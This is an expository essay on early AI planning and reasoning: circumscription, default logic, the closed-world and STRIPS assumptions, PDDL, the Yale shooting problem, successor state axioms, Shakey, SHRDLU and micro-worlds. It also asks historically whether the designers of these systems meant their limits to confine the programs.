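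Circumscription can rule out the bridge and the helicopter, since neither the puzzle nor common knowledge implies that either exists. But the same reasoning seems to rule out oars, which the puzzle doesn't mention either, and without oars nobody can row. McCarthy answers that common knowledge about boats takes the form of a rule that people can use a boat to cross a river unless something is wrong with it or something else prevents its use. Missing oars count as something wrong with the boat, so a program that keeps the set of such problems as small as possible infers that the boat is usable.

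| Unmentioned possibility | What the program minimizes | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A bridge | bridges | There is no bridge |
| A helicopter | helicopters | There is no helicopter |
| A leak | things that prevent the use of the boat | No leak prevents the crossing |
| Missing oars | things that prevent the use of the boat | The boat does not lack oars |
| A sea monster | things that prevent the use of the boat | No monster prevents the crossing |

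To get these results, the program has to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a thing that may or may not exist. McCarthy expected some philosophers to object, and challenged them to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without treating it as a thing. The suggestion of hanging on to the outside of the boat is harder to exclude because it requires no new object. A program would have to minimize the ways of using a boat as well as the objects on the scene.

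### Puzzles and real rivers

According to McCarthy, circumscription seems to work as a rule of inference in puzzles but as a rule of conjecture in life. By convention, nothing exists in a river-crossing puzzle beyond what the text and common knowledge imply, so someone who proposes a bridge has misunderstood what kind of question it is. But if six people actually asked you at a riverbank how to cross, you would treat "there is no bridge" as a hypothesis and might look upstream before loading the boat.

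His 1984 draft helps to explain the difference. It lists conventions of communication among the uses of nonmonotonic reasoning. If a customer hires someone to build a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top, the customer can refuse to pay, even though nobody said that the bird could fly. If the bird is a penguin, the customer should have said so. The convention works even if most of the birds people order cages for can't fly, because it only settles who has to mention what. A puzzle's author has a similar duty to mention a bridge that matters, but nobody has that duty at a real river, so the lack of any mention there is weaker evidence that there is no bridge.

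A planner can treat its description as a puzzle or as a conjecture about the world. McCarthy wrote that a program might circumscribe some facts, make a plan from the result and carry it out immediately, or might more cautiously look first for facts that would change the plan. The box robot's planner treats its description as a puzzle when it sends the robot straight at the door. If it treated the description as a conjecture about a real building, it would have a reason to make the robot try the handle first.

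In both cases, new information overrides the conclusion. McCarthy considers adding the sentence "There is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak." This doesn't contradict anything in the puzzle, but the program can no longer conclude that there is no bridge or that the boat is usable, and the number triples no longer represent the problem correctly. A program with information about how people use bridges can now plan to walk upstream and cross there. If its designer had instead prohibited plans that use bridges, adding the bridge would not have made this plan available.

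### Why not use probabilities?

Some people had suggested to McCarthy that a program could ignore the bridge because a bridge is improbable. He replied that nobody can assign a probability to the whole story about missionaries and cannibals, so it is hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge given that story. His main objection was that people need a list of possibilities before they can assign probabilities, and they settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before bridges or sea monsters occur to them. Something other than probability must therefore produce the normal reading.

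A defender of probabilities could answer that the list doesn't have to name every possibility, because it could include one catch-all entry, "something prevents the use of the boat", with a small probability. McCarthy's own method relies on a similar catch-all, so he could hardly object to the entry, though he could still ask where the number comes from.

By 1984, McCarthy had softened his position. He wrote that ordinary probabilities "would be fine if we had the numbers", and that circumscription is useful when the numbers are unavailable or inconvenient. He described one use of circumscription as a streamlined way to express probabilities very close to zero or one. He still saw an advantage in it, which was that the space of possibilities need not be fixed in advance. A program can conjecture that the cases it knows about are the only ones, and add others later without changing its rules.

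Researchers also disagree about whether defaults are about frequency. Reiter and Criscuolo distinguished "most voters prefer Carter", which is only a statistic, from "most birds fly", which also describes a normal bird. They thought only the second justifies an assumption about an individual. Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011), argue that Reiter's rule concerns what a program has no information about and does not capture "most". A program can lack information about something whether it is common or rare.

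One example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Most Quakers are doves, most Republicans are hawks, and nobody is both a dove and a hawk. Default logic gives two extensions, one with Nixon as a dove and one with Nixon as a hawk. Denecker and colleagues think it more rational to apply neither default, because we know in advance that at least one of them is wrong about Nixon and both may be. Reiter and Criscuolo also wanted no conclusion in such a case, but had to rewrite both defaults to get it.

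In another example, most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and Boris is either Swedish or Japanese. It seems reasonable to expect that Boris has blond or black hair. Default logic doesn't give this conclusion, because a program can't establish the prerequisite of either default. Someone reasoning from frequencies could reach it, since it is likely whichever country Boris comes from.

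McCarthy also concedes in his 1984 draft that circumscription does not weigh evidence and suits cases where the information permits a snap decision. This is a limitation for a planner, because some mistakes do more harm than others. A jammed wheel might waste a minute, while a box that stops suddenly against a bolt might throw off the vase. Neither default logic nor circumscription has a built-in measure of that harm, so a designer who wants the robot to be more careful about the vase has to write the caution into the rules by hand, as in the default about the train.

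## The STRIPS assumption: what is not stated does not change

Defaults and circumscription help a planner decide what is true at one moment. The planner also has to predict what will be true after an action, when almost everything in its description of the world should stay the same. Fikes and Nilsson handled this without any new logic. Their planner edits a list of facts and keeps whatever the edit doesn't change.

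### Preconditions, delete lists and add lists

A STRIPS operator has a precondition, a delete list and an add list. The planner may apply the operator only if it can prove the precondition from the current world model. It then removes whatever is on the delete list and inserts whatever is on the add list. The 1971 paper by Fikes and Nilsson gives the example push(k, m, n), for pushing object k from place m to place n. With the rooms of the box example filled in and the conditions about the door included, the operator is:

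- **Precondition:** in(robot, A), in(box, A), connects(door, A, B), not locked(door)
- **Delete list:** in(robot, A), in(box, A)
- **Add list:** in(robot, B), in(box, B)

Suppose for the moment that the planner accepts that the door is not locked. STRIPS then finds the plan in five steps:

1. It tries to prove the goal, in(box, B), from the starting description, and fails.
2. It looks for an operator that would let it complete the proof, and finds that push has in(box, B) on its add list.
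3. It takes the precondition of push as its next goal, and proves it from the starting description.
4. It removes in(robot, A) and in(box, A) from the description and inserts in(robot, B) and in(box, B).
5. It tries to prove the original goal from the new description, and succeeds.

The fact connects(door, A, B) still holds after step 4 because it is on neither the add list nor the delete list. The planner never had to check whether pushing a box could disconnect a door from a room.

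For a description S that contains only basic facts, the whole update is one line:

new S = (S − delete list) ∪ add list

Abdulaziz and Lammich, in *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, define it this way in a version of STRIPS that a proof-checking program has verified. They delete first and add second, so a fact on both lists ends up in the description. They remark that this convention seems to be generally agreed.

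### What the lists save

Fikes and Nilsson wanted to improve on a planner by Cordell Green, which did everything by logical proof. In Green's system, every fact that could change carried a label for the state in which it held. An operator was an axiom, such as "if the robot is at x in state s, then it is at y in the state that results from going from x to y in s". To find a plan, the system proved that some state satisfied the goal and read the actions off the proof.

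That axiom implies nothing about the boxes, so Green's system also needed an axiom that an object stays where it is when the robot moves. Axioms of this kind are called frame axioms. Few actions affect any given fact, so Brachman and Levesque estimate that a designer needs about 2 × A × F frame axioms for A actions and F facts that can change.

A small domain with 10 actions, 50 facts, and 3 effects per action has 10 × 50 = 500 pairs of an action and a fact. The action changes the fact in 30 of these pairs and leaves it unchanged in the other 470. Each of the 470 needs two frame axioms, one for when the fact stays true and one for when it stays false, which makes 940 in total. With STRIPS operators, the designer writes 30 list entries, one for each change.

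The gap widens as the problem grows. With 100 actions, 500 facts and still 3 effects per action, a designer would need 99,400 frame axioms or 300 list entries. One general axiom can often cover many objects, so the actions and facts counted here are best understood as kinds of action and kinds of fact.

The lists also save memory. A planner may consider many possible futures, each with its own world model. Fikes and Nilsson expected a robot's starting model to contain hundreds of formulas about rooms, walls and doors, so in their 1970 note they stored all the formulas once. For each later model, they recorded only which starting formulas were gone and which new ones had appeared.

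### Deleted did not mean false

People often describe STRIPS as a planner whose world model lists the true facts and treats all others as false. That is accurate for most planners that use STRIPS operators today, but not for the original program. It stored formulas of first-order logic, which could include negations and general rules, and it answered questions about them by proof. According to the 1971 paper, the delete list contains formulas that "might no longer be true". A deleted fact therefore became unknown. (Fikes and Nilsson were not quite consistent about this, since an earlier summary in the same paper describes the deleted formulas simply as no longer true.)

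In one of their examples, a robot that goes from one place to another may end up facing a different way, so the operator deletes any fact about its direction and adds no new one. If missing facts counted as false, the robot would then be facing no direction at all.

The 1970 note works through a problem with a robot at place a, object B at place b and object C at place c. The goal is to have B at place k and C anywhere but c. In the solution, the robot goes to c, pushes C to b, and then pushes B from b to k. The first push deletes the fact that C is at c. Under the closed-world assumption, that deletion alone would have achieved half of the goal. STRIPS instead had to prove that C was not at c, using C's new position, a general formula that nothing is in two places at once, and the fact that b and c are different places.

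The original STRIPS would therefore not have sent the box robot into the locked door. It could not have proved "not locked(door)" from the description, so it would have found no plan. The rule that an action leaves unmentioned facts unchanged also works in a planner that treats missing facts as unknown.

### How unlisted facts became false

Storing arbitrary formulas made updates risky. Suppose the designer adds the true statement that the box is not in room B to the starting description. Pushing the box into room B adds in(box, B), but the delete list contains only facts about room A, so the earlier statement stays. The description is now contradictory, and a planner that works by proof can prove any goal from it.

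To keep the model consistent, the deletion rule in the 1970 note removed every formula that mentioned a deleted fact, even in negated form. But the rule did not cover conflicts with the add list, such as the one caused by the statement about room B. In *Formalization of STRIPS in situation calculus* (1985), McCarthy credits Vladimir Lifschitz with noticing that true additions could make STRIPS inconsistent in this way, and calls it a defect.

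The contradiction can't arise if the description contains only basic positive facts, which never contradict each other. Later researchers mostly used STRIPS operators in this restricted form. A state became a set of basic facts, and it was natural to treat the set as complete. McCarthy's note does so for a small world of toy blocks by stating that one block is on another if and only if the pair appears in a short list.

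The convention became part of a standard language in 1998, when the committee for a planning competition published the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) so that researchers could test different planners on the same problems. The manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), contains both rules about missing information. A fact that the initial description doesn't list is false, unless the designer declares the requirement ":open-world", and a fact that an action's effects don't mention keeps its truth value.

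PDDL uses negated effects instead of a delete list. To remove the fact that a is on b, the designer writes the effect "not on(a, b)", which makes that fact false. An effect can't contain "or", so an action can't leave the planner knowing only that a box is in one of two rooms. So if the description is complete at the start, it remains complete after every action.

Few planners, if any, seem to have supported ":open-world". The manual's committee expected few planners to handle the whole language, so each problem declares the features it needs, and a planner can reject problems it can't handle. PDDL grew out of the language of an earlier planner, UCPOP, and the manual's shorthand for the features associated with UCPOP does not include ":open-world".

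The manual also includes a stronger option, ":true-negation", under which "not" has its ordinary logical meaning. The committee warned that it was hard to understand how this option interacts with general rules. For example, if R is true whenever P and Q are, and an action makes R false while P and Q are both true, then either P or Q must become false. Nothing determines which, and the committee disclaimed responsibility for the outcome.

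For the next competition, the organisers removed both options. *Subset of PDDL for the AIPS2000 Planning Competition* (2000) allows only three requirements, covering basic STRIPS actions, a richer class of actions, and object types. The initial description may contain only positive facts, and a footnote applies the closed-world assumption to any fact not listed. In 1998, a designer could leave an object undeclared if the initial facts made its type clear. A revision of the 2000 document required every problem to list all its objects, so domain closure also became part of the format.

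For such planners, the closed-world assumption makes a difference only when a condition contains "not" or a statement about whether two names refer to the same thing. Abdulaziz and Lammich prove that a condition made of basic facts joined by "and" or "or" follows from the listed facts alone exactly when it follows from those facts plus all the negations that the assumption adds.

The organisers of the 2000 competition had removed negative preconditions from basic STRIPS actions. With these actions and a goal that also contained no negation, a planner would find the same plans whether it treated unlisted facts as false or unknown. In the box example, only the condition "not locked(door)" depends on the assumption, and that condition sends the robot into the door.

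### Two opposite defaults

In the 1978 survey, Reiter expressed the rule about change as a default. He credited the idea to Erik Sandewall and the name "STRIPS assumption" to Richard Waldinger. Suppose someone paints box 7 blue and we want to know whether cube 33 is still where it was. A program using the default tries to prove that the cube is not there, fails, and concludes that it is.

Reiter called this rule a dual of the closed-world assumption, because the two draw opposite conclusions from a failed proof:

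| | Closed-world assumption | STRIPS assumption |
|---|---|---|
| What the program fails to prove | The fact is true | The fact has stopped being true |
| What it concludes | The fact is false | The fact is still true |
| What the designer can leave out | Negative facts | Frame axioms |
| When the conclusion is wrong | The description lacks a true fact | The operator lacks an effect |

The two rules can give opposite answers, so a program can't apply both to every fact at every moment. Suppose the vase is in room A before the push, and the description doesn't settle where it is afterwards. Under the closed-world assumption, the vase is no longer in A, because the program can't prove that it is, but under the STRIPS assumption it is still there, because the program can't prove that it isn't. PDDL avoids the conflict by applying the closed-world assumption only to the initial description and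 then using the actions' effects to work out every later state.

### When the predictions are correct

A planner that only edits a set of positive facts can't detect a badly written operator. If the designer leaves in(box, A) off the delete list, the box will be in both rooms after the push, and nothing in the description will contradict this. Reiter pointed out that a program can leave out negative knowledge when answering questions but needs it to check updates, for example to reject an entry in which two blocks each support the other.

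In *On the Semantics of STRIPS* (1987), Lifschitz gave conditions under which a planner's predictions are guaranteed to be true. The conditions compare an operator with the real action it describes. An operator is sound if, in every state where its precondition is true:

- the robot can actually carry out the action;
- every basic fact that was true before and is not on the delete list is still true afterwards;
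- everything on the add list is true afterwards.

The starting description must also be true of the actual starting state. The conditions restrict which kinds of formula a description or an add list may contain, to avoid the contradiction about room B. The simplest restriction allows only basic facts.

If all these conditions hold, the robot can carry out every step of any plan the planner accepts, and the final description will be true of the world. The proof takes one action at a time. The starting description is true, so the first action's precondition is true and the robot can perform that action. By the other two conditions, the updated description is then true, and the same argument applies to each later action.

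*Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, part of Abdulaziz and Lammich's work, contains a computer-checked proof of the theorem for planners that treat missing facts as false. This version also requires that every basic fact that was false and is not on the add list stays false, and that every deleted fact is false afterwards unless the action also adds it. Any basic fact missing from the starting description must also be false at the start.

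The extra conditions leave the designer fewer ways to be cautious. Under Lifschitz's original conditions, a designer who isn't sure whether a fact survives an action can safely delete it. The operator that deletes the robot's direction is sound under those conditions, because the deletion only leaves the direction unspecified. If missing facts are treated as false, the same operator is unsound, because the deletion then implies that the robot faces no direction, when it always faces one.

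In the box example, the locked door makes the starting description false under the closed-world assumption. A bolt through the box violates the first condition on operators, since the precondition is true but the robot can't perform the push. The vase violates the second, because the push carries the vase along and makes in(vase, A) false, although in(vase, A) is not on the delete list. The unlisted trolley violates no condition, because the theorem guarantees only that an accepted plan works, not that it is the best one.

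A designer who remembers the vase can repair the operator by adding an effect that moves everything standing on the box. The PDDL manual uses a similar effect in an example by Edwin Pednault, in which moving a briefcase also moves everything inside it. The goal is to have the briefcase and a dictionary at the office while a paycheck, which starts in the briefcase, stays at home. The planner can predict that the paycheck would travel with the briefcase, so it has to take the paycheck out first.

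### The Yale shooting problem

STRIPS predicts the effects of an action by editing lists of facts. McCarthy hoped to derive such predictions in logic, using circumscription to minimize abnormality so that most facts would persist through most events.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this proposal on a very small example, now known as the Yale shooting problem. A person is alive at the start. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person. There are four axioms:

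- The person is alive at the start.
- The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
- If anyone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
- Every fact persists through every event unless it is abnormal with respect to that event.

No axiom connects waiting with any change, so the person should be dead at the end. But the axioms have two minimal models:

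| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | Alive, loaded | Alive, loaded | Dead | The shot ends "alive" |
| Unintended model | Alive, loaded | Alive, not loaded | Alive | The wait ends "loaded" |

In the unintended model, the gun somehow becomes unloaded during the wait. That is abnormal, but the shot then kills nobody and so is not abnormal. Both models contain exactly one abnormality, and no model contains fewer. Circumscription therefore does not rule out either, and it yields only the conclusion that the person is alive or dead at the end.

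Hanks and McDermott got the same result from Reiter's default logic, which produces two extensions, and from a nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped develop. They found this surprising, because several extensions usually come from defaults that openly conflict, like those about Quakers and Republicans. Here the only default is that things are normal, and its applications at different times conflict. If we assume that the wait was normal, the gun was still loaded, so the shot must have been abnormal. If we first assume that the shot was normal, we can reason backwards that the gun was not loaded, so the wait must have been abnormal.

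People avoid the second line of reasoning because they start from the earliest event and work forward. Yoav Shoham proposed a logic that prefers models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and Lifschitz proposed a form of circumscription in which the designer can give earlier moments priority. Hanks and McDermott objected that the preference for late abnormalities was then the real theory, and circumscription only a complicated way to write it down. They also thought the preference was not always right, since if years passed between the loading and the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

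Their paper won a best-paper award, and they revised it as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). The paper undermined the hope that a general-purpose logic of defaults would solve the frame problem without further work. It did not threaten STRIPS, because a STRIPS planner computes each state from the one before it and so already has the forward order that the logics lacked. A wait operator has empty add and delete lists, so the description after the wait is the same as before, and the gun is still loaded.

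### Successor state axioms

Logicians also found a solution that needs no defaults. In 1987, Andrew Haas proposed writing down what could have caused each kind of change, an approach Schubert describes in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem*. For example, if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. From this one axiom, a program can infer that the robot is still holding the object after any other action, such as painting a wall or turning on a light.

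Reiter turned the idea into a general method in 1991. For each fact F, the designer first collects every condition under which an action makes F true, and every condition under which an action makes F false. A successor state axiom then combines them:

A fact F is true after action a if and only if a makes F true, or F was already true and a does not make it false.

By the axiom for the box, the box is in room B after an action if and only if the action pushed it there, or it was already there and the action did not push it out. The small example with 50 facts needs 50 of these axioms, one for each fact, instead of 940 frame axioms.

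McCarthy's 1985 formula for STRIPS has almost the same form. An entry is in the database after an action if and only if the action added it, or it was there before and the action did not delete it. Reiter's axiom is about what is true rather than what is in a database, so it doesn't require complete information about the starting state. If nobody knows whether the door is locked, the axiom for locks implies that a push doesn't change whether it is, so the planner still doesn't know afterwards. If the robot then finds that the door is locked, the planner can infer that it was locked before the push.

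The Yale shooting problem disappears as well. The gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event was loading it, or it was loaded before and the event did not unload it. Waiting does not unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired. The unintended model violates this axiom, so there is no need to compare abnormalities.

Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, accepts that successor state axioms solve the problem of writing down what doesn't change, but treats reasoning with those axioms as a separate problem. A program may still have to prove, action by action, that a vase nobody touched has not moved, whereas a STRIPS planner just leaves the vase's location in its list of facts.

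Successor state axioms also depend on the designer having thought of everything that can change a fact. Brachman and Levesque begin their account of the solution by assuming that the designer has written down all the effects of actions. If the designer forgets that a vase on top of the box moves with it, the axiom for the vase implies that it stays in room A, and the planner makes the same mistake that STRIPS would.

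In one respect, omitting a cause of change does more harm with successor state axioms than with defaults. Suppose we watch the shooting and see that the person survives. The natural explanation is that something unloaded the gun during the wait. Circumscription gives this result because the observation rules out the intended model and leaves the other one. With successor state axioms, the observation contradicts the axioms, and somebody has to rewrite them. Reiter's method lets a designer leave open whether a door is locked, but it gives the planner no way to allow for a cause of change that the designer never listed.

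## Whether the designers meant to confine their planners

Whichever of these rules a planner uses, its plans depend on what the designer thought to include. To decide whether the designers meant this limit as confinement, we can turn the definition of confinement into two questions:

- Did someone adopt the limit in order to restrict what the system could consider or affect?
- Did they want it to hold even when new information arrived, or when crossing it would have given a better plan?

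A limit counts as confinement only if both answers are yes. The switches that limited the rotation of Shakey's television camera probably qualify. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's technical reports, describes a camera that could turn 180 degrees to either side, with a switch at each end of that range that stopped the rotation and signalled an emergency circuit. The engineers presumably wanted to protect the machine, and the switches stopped the motor even if the program had ordered a further turn.

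### The reasons the authors gave

Reiter's motive was to save space. In the 1978 survey, Reiter's "one very good reason" for reading an airline schedule under the closed-world assumption was that the negative facts vastly outnumber the positive ones. Suppose an airline serves 100 cities and flies 300 direct routes. There are 9,900 ways to pick a departure city and a different destination, so a complete description would need 9,600 entries for flights that don't exist.

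Reiter found the same imbalance in a small scene with a table, three cubes and two pyramids. Five positive facts describe which object supports which. A program that works by ordinary proof also needs eight negative facts about particular objects and seven general ones, such as that nothing supports itself. Under the closed-world assumption, the program can answer questions without any of these fifteen. Reiter had already proved in 1977 that a consistent Horn database gives the same closed-world answers with or without the clauses that only rule something out. A designer who wanted to restrain a program would probably want its prohibitions to affect its answers.

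Reiter accepted the assumption only where the records were complete. If the airline added a route, the program would use it. In the box example, the assumption even lets the planner choose a push that it would otherwise have to rule out.

Fikes and Nilsson had a different problem, getting a planner to work at all. In their 1993 retrospective, they recall that Green's system had drawn their attention to how hard it was to specify in logic what an action leaves unchanged. Default logic and circumscription did not exist yet. "Frustrated" by these difficulties and driven by the "pragmatic objective" of an effective plan generator, they turned to what they call "ad hoc" representations of actions, and so developed the add and delete lists.

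They acknowledge how much STRIPS left out. It assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. They describe its solution to the frame problem as "vague and flawed", and suggest that such severe simplifications were perhaps necessary for early progress. The memoir's account of their intent matches what they built at the time, in particular the program that supervised Shakey while it carried out a plan. It is still not ideal evidence, because they wrote it two decades later and people often make their past motives sound neater than they were.

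That program, the execution monitor, existed because the world often didn't match the planner's predictions. For each step of a plan, it had a list of the facts that had to be true for the plan to work from that step on. After every step, it checked whether the goal was already true. If not, it checked the conditions for each step, working backwards from the last, and carried out the first step it found whose conditions held. If it found none, it called for a new plan.

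Suppose the box robot's plan is to drive to the box and then push it into room B. If a colleague carries the box into room B while the robot is on its way, the monitor detects that the goal is true and stops. If the colleague only moves the box to another corner of room A, the robot isn't next to it and can't push it, but the conditions for driving to the box still hold, so the robot drives to it again. In both cases, the robot acts on new information instead of the planner's prediction.

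The monitor sometimes passed over a better plan because it gave priority to reusing the old one, even when a new plan made from the robot's actual position might have been more efficient. Fikes and Nilsson explain that they assumed replanning took a lot of computing time. This priority could rule out a better plan, as confinement would, but its purpose was to save that time.

McCarthy wanted to reproduce common sense, although one passage, read alone, could suggest that he wanted to stop a clever problem-solver from finding ways around the intended solution. In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of his 1980 article on circumscription, the exasperated questioner regards the solver as an "inventive dunce" and looks for a mode of reasoning that will "settle his hash once and for all".

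But McCarthy refused to write such a restriction into the puzzle. A mention of a bridge would overturn the conclusion that there was none, and he wrote that this was "just what we want".

### Worlds built to fit the program

There is still a good case that the limits were deliberate. Designers decided that a planner would have words for boxes and doors but none for trolleys. Some went further and built a test world that contained little their programs couldn't handle.

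The reports that Nilsson collected describe Shakey's surroundings as "real, but contrived". The engineers simplified the room to suit the robot's vision. The objects were specially made boxes and wedges with flat, unmarked sides painted uniformly in red, grey or white. The engineers had first used black paint for contrast, but black reflected too little light to the range-finder, so they switched to red, which still looked dark to the camera. They chose floor tiles with no detectable markings and put a dark moulding along the bottom of the walls. Light walls and evenly spaced fluorescent lamps removed most of the shadows.

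The engineers said they wanted surroundings simple enough for the existing vision programs to be useful, but complex enough to expose their weaknesses. The first report, from 1966, gives the project's objective as a machine that could "function independently in realistic environments". Under its ground rules, the team would keep the hardware simple and do no extensive research on vision, so that it could concentrate on planning and control. The robot's surroundings could be simple at first but had to be large, which would force the team to find efficient ways to represent them.

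At first, the cable connecting Shakey to its computer limited how far the robot could travel. The engineers replaced the cable with radio links, which let the robot go further from the computer room. They could have kept the cable if they had wanted the robot to stay close.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Terry Winograd chose an even smaller world for SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about toy blocks. In *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, Winograd (1973) explains that people combine grammar, meaning and general knowledge to understand a sentence, so a program that handled only one of these would not be enough. But nobody could give a program everything a person knows. Winograd therefore picked "a tiny bit of the world to talk about", in which the program could have all three kinds of knowledge and he could study how they worked together.

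The tiny world consisted of a table, a box, some blocks and pyramids, and a simulated arm, all displayed on a screen. The program had complete information about basic properties such as location. When the user said that five blocks had earlier been to the left of the box, the program replied that there had been four and listed them. But it did not treat everything outside its records as false. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it found no example in the scene and answered that it didn't know.

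Users could also extend SHRDLU's world as they talked to it. When the user said that they owned the blue pyramid, the program accepted this and used it in later answers. It did not know the word "steeple", so the user defined one as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid. The program added the definition to its dictionary. When the user then asked for a steeple, it worked out a plan and built one. A designer who wanted to confine the program to its original vocabulary would not have let users add to it.

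Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led artificial intelligence research at MIT, called such simplified settings "micro-worlds", meaning highly simplified models of some subject, in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (1970). (ARPA, the Advanced Research Projects Agency, was a funding agency of the US Department of Defense.) They described a micro-world as a fairyland in which almost every statement would be false if taken as a claim about the real world.

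They illustrate the use of a false model with an engineer studying a mechanical system. The engineer first assumes perfectly rigid parts and no friction, and calculates that the system offers infinite resistance at a certain frequency. The engineer knows from experience that this absurd result indicates a resonance near that frequency. The next model adds damping, and the infinite value becomes a pair of finite resonances close together. The engineer might add nonlinear effects in a third model to examine the resonances in detail. Each micro-world is useful for a while, and then the engineer replaces it with a better one.

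Minsky and Papert planned to treat their own micro-worlds in the same way. They hoped for programs with more capacity on "real (instead of toy) problems", and one of their goals for machine vision was to analyse a desk littered with books, pens and telephones. *Vision and Description*, a later progress report from the same laboratory, says the researchers wanted to collect several micro-worlds and eventually "knit them together". It also defends the laboratory's effort on special problems, arguing that in a young science, a thorough understanding of a few particular problems leads to discoveries that general speculation would miss. *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* lists "Vision outside the Blocks World" among the laboratory's plans.

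### Choosing a problem and restraining a system

These designers limited their programs deliberately, but such a limit can serve different purposes. A swimming teacher may keep beginners in the shallow end because they can learn there, while a lifeguard may keep them there because people have drowned in the deep end. If a beginner then swam a length of the pool, the teacher would be delighted, but the lifeguard would try to stop it.

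The makers of the early planners and micro-worlds were teachers by this standard. They counted it as progress when a program could handle a new object, a new word or a messier room. None of them described such a result as an escape or proposed a way to prevent it.

Decision theory has a close parallel in the "small worlds" of the statistician Leonard Savage, who openly presented them as a simplification. His book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) set out a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. In principle, people applying the theory would consider every way the world might be and choose one plan for their whole lives. Savage thought this far beyond anyone's power, even for planning a picnic, and proposed that people apply the theory to small worlds instead.

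Savage's best-known example is about an omelette. You have broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg may be rotten. You can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away:

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
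| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

This small world has only two states. Each combines an enormous number of more detailed states, which differ in things like the weather and who is coming to breakfast. The cook ignores those differences because they probably don't affect the decision. Savage worried that a small world might lead to different probabilities from the larger world it came from, and he admitted he had no general rule for choosing a good small world. He treated that choice as a matter of judgment and experience.

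Savage's omelette table does not confine the cook, who chose what to include in it and can add a row if a neighbour brings fresh eggs. A planner's description has a similar purpose, but someone else chooses what it includes. A designer could use this to restrain a planner. Whether that would work is a separate question from why the early designers limited their descriptions.

### Dreyfus's objection

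In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the makers of micro-worlds had misunderstood what they were simplifying, and that a micro-world is not a small piece of the everyday world. In his view, an activity such as buying or bargaining makes sense only against a background of human purposes and practices, so researchers could not describe each activity separately and then assemble the everyday world from the parts.

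Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1988), in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, explain the reasoning by comparing it with physics. Physicists can start with a simple, isolated system and gradually add complications, because the same laws presumably govern both. According to the essay, researchers in artificial intelligence assumed without argument that everyday life could be built up in the same way.

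The essay draws on two philosophers to explain why it might not be. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that it makes no sense to speak of a chair's simple parts without saying for what purpose. A carpenter might list the legs and the seat, and a chemist might list cellulose and glue. Whoever divides a situation into facts for a computer has therefore already decided what matters. Martin Heidegger argued that someone using a hammer exercises a skill in a setting of tools, jobs and social roles, and need not think of any of this as a set of facts.

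A conversation between two children in the 1970 proposal shows what the two sides disagreed about. Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. A program that took Janet literally would record that the ball is bad. Minsky and Papert point out that the ball is nice and that Janet is trying to lower the value Bill puts on it. To infer this, a program needs a small theory of bargaining, which requires knowledge of owning, wanting, pretending, and how children compare sweets with toys.

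Dreyfus would say that this list has no end. Minsky and Papert expected the objection and replied that it "is not endless. It is only large". They thought that new concepts would become harder to find, and that a powerful intelligence could get by with the equivalent of fewer than a million statements. Dreyfus (1998) recalled in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* that Minsky once expected about 100,000 facts to be enough for common sense, and that a generation later Minsky considered the problem the hardest science had ever undertaken.

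A second reply is that a micro-world can be useful without being a piece of the real world, as the engineer's frictionless model was. I think this is right, but the engineer succeeds by knowing which of the model's results to distrust, and that knowledge isn't in the model. Minsky and Papert accepted this, and said that a central problem of the field was how to use such models without being misled by them.

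Winograd also conceded that SHRDLU made only the most primitive use of reasoning about what a speaker is getting at. If someone says "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke", we would normally assume that the bottle broke. If the speaker has just asked where the toolbox is, though, we realize that it was the table. Large language models now handle such sentences easily, which counts against any claim that computers never could. But they learned to do it from vast amounts of text, not through anyone combining micro-worlds.

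Dreyfus questioned whether researchers could get from a micro-world to the everyday world, which assumes that they were trying to. If he was right, they had chosen a starting point that could not take them there. That is a serious criticism of a research programme, but it doesn't suggest that they wanted to confine their programs.

### Edwards and the Cold War

The historian Paul Edwards offers a different reason for suspicion. In *The Closed World* (1996), he argues that computers helped create and sustain an American Cold War vision of the whole globe as one bounded battlefield that the United States could watch and control centrally through technology. His examples include SAGE, a computerized air-defence network, and the electronic sensors that American forces scattered along supply routes in the Vietnam War. He places artificial intelligence in the same culture, partly because the military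 paid for much of it.

Edwards's title and Reiter's assumption share the phrase "closed world" by coincidence. Edwards took it from literary criticism, where it describes plays that trap their characters in one enclosed setting. But AI research did have a military connection. ARPA sponsored Shakey under contracts with an Air Force development centre, the Army Research Office and NASA, and it also supported Minsky and Papert's laboratory.

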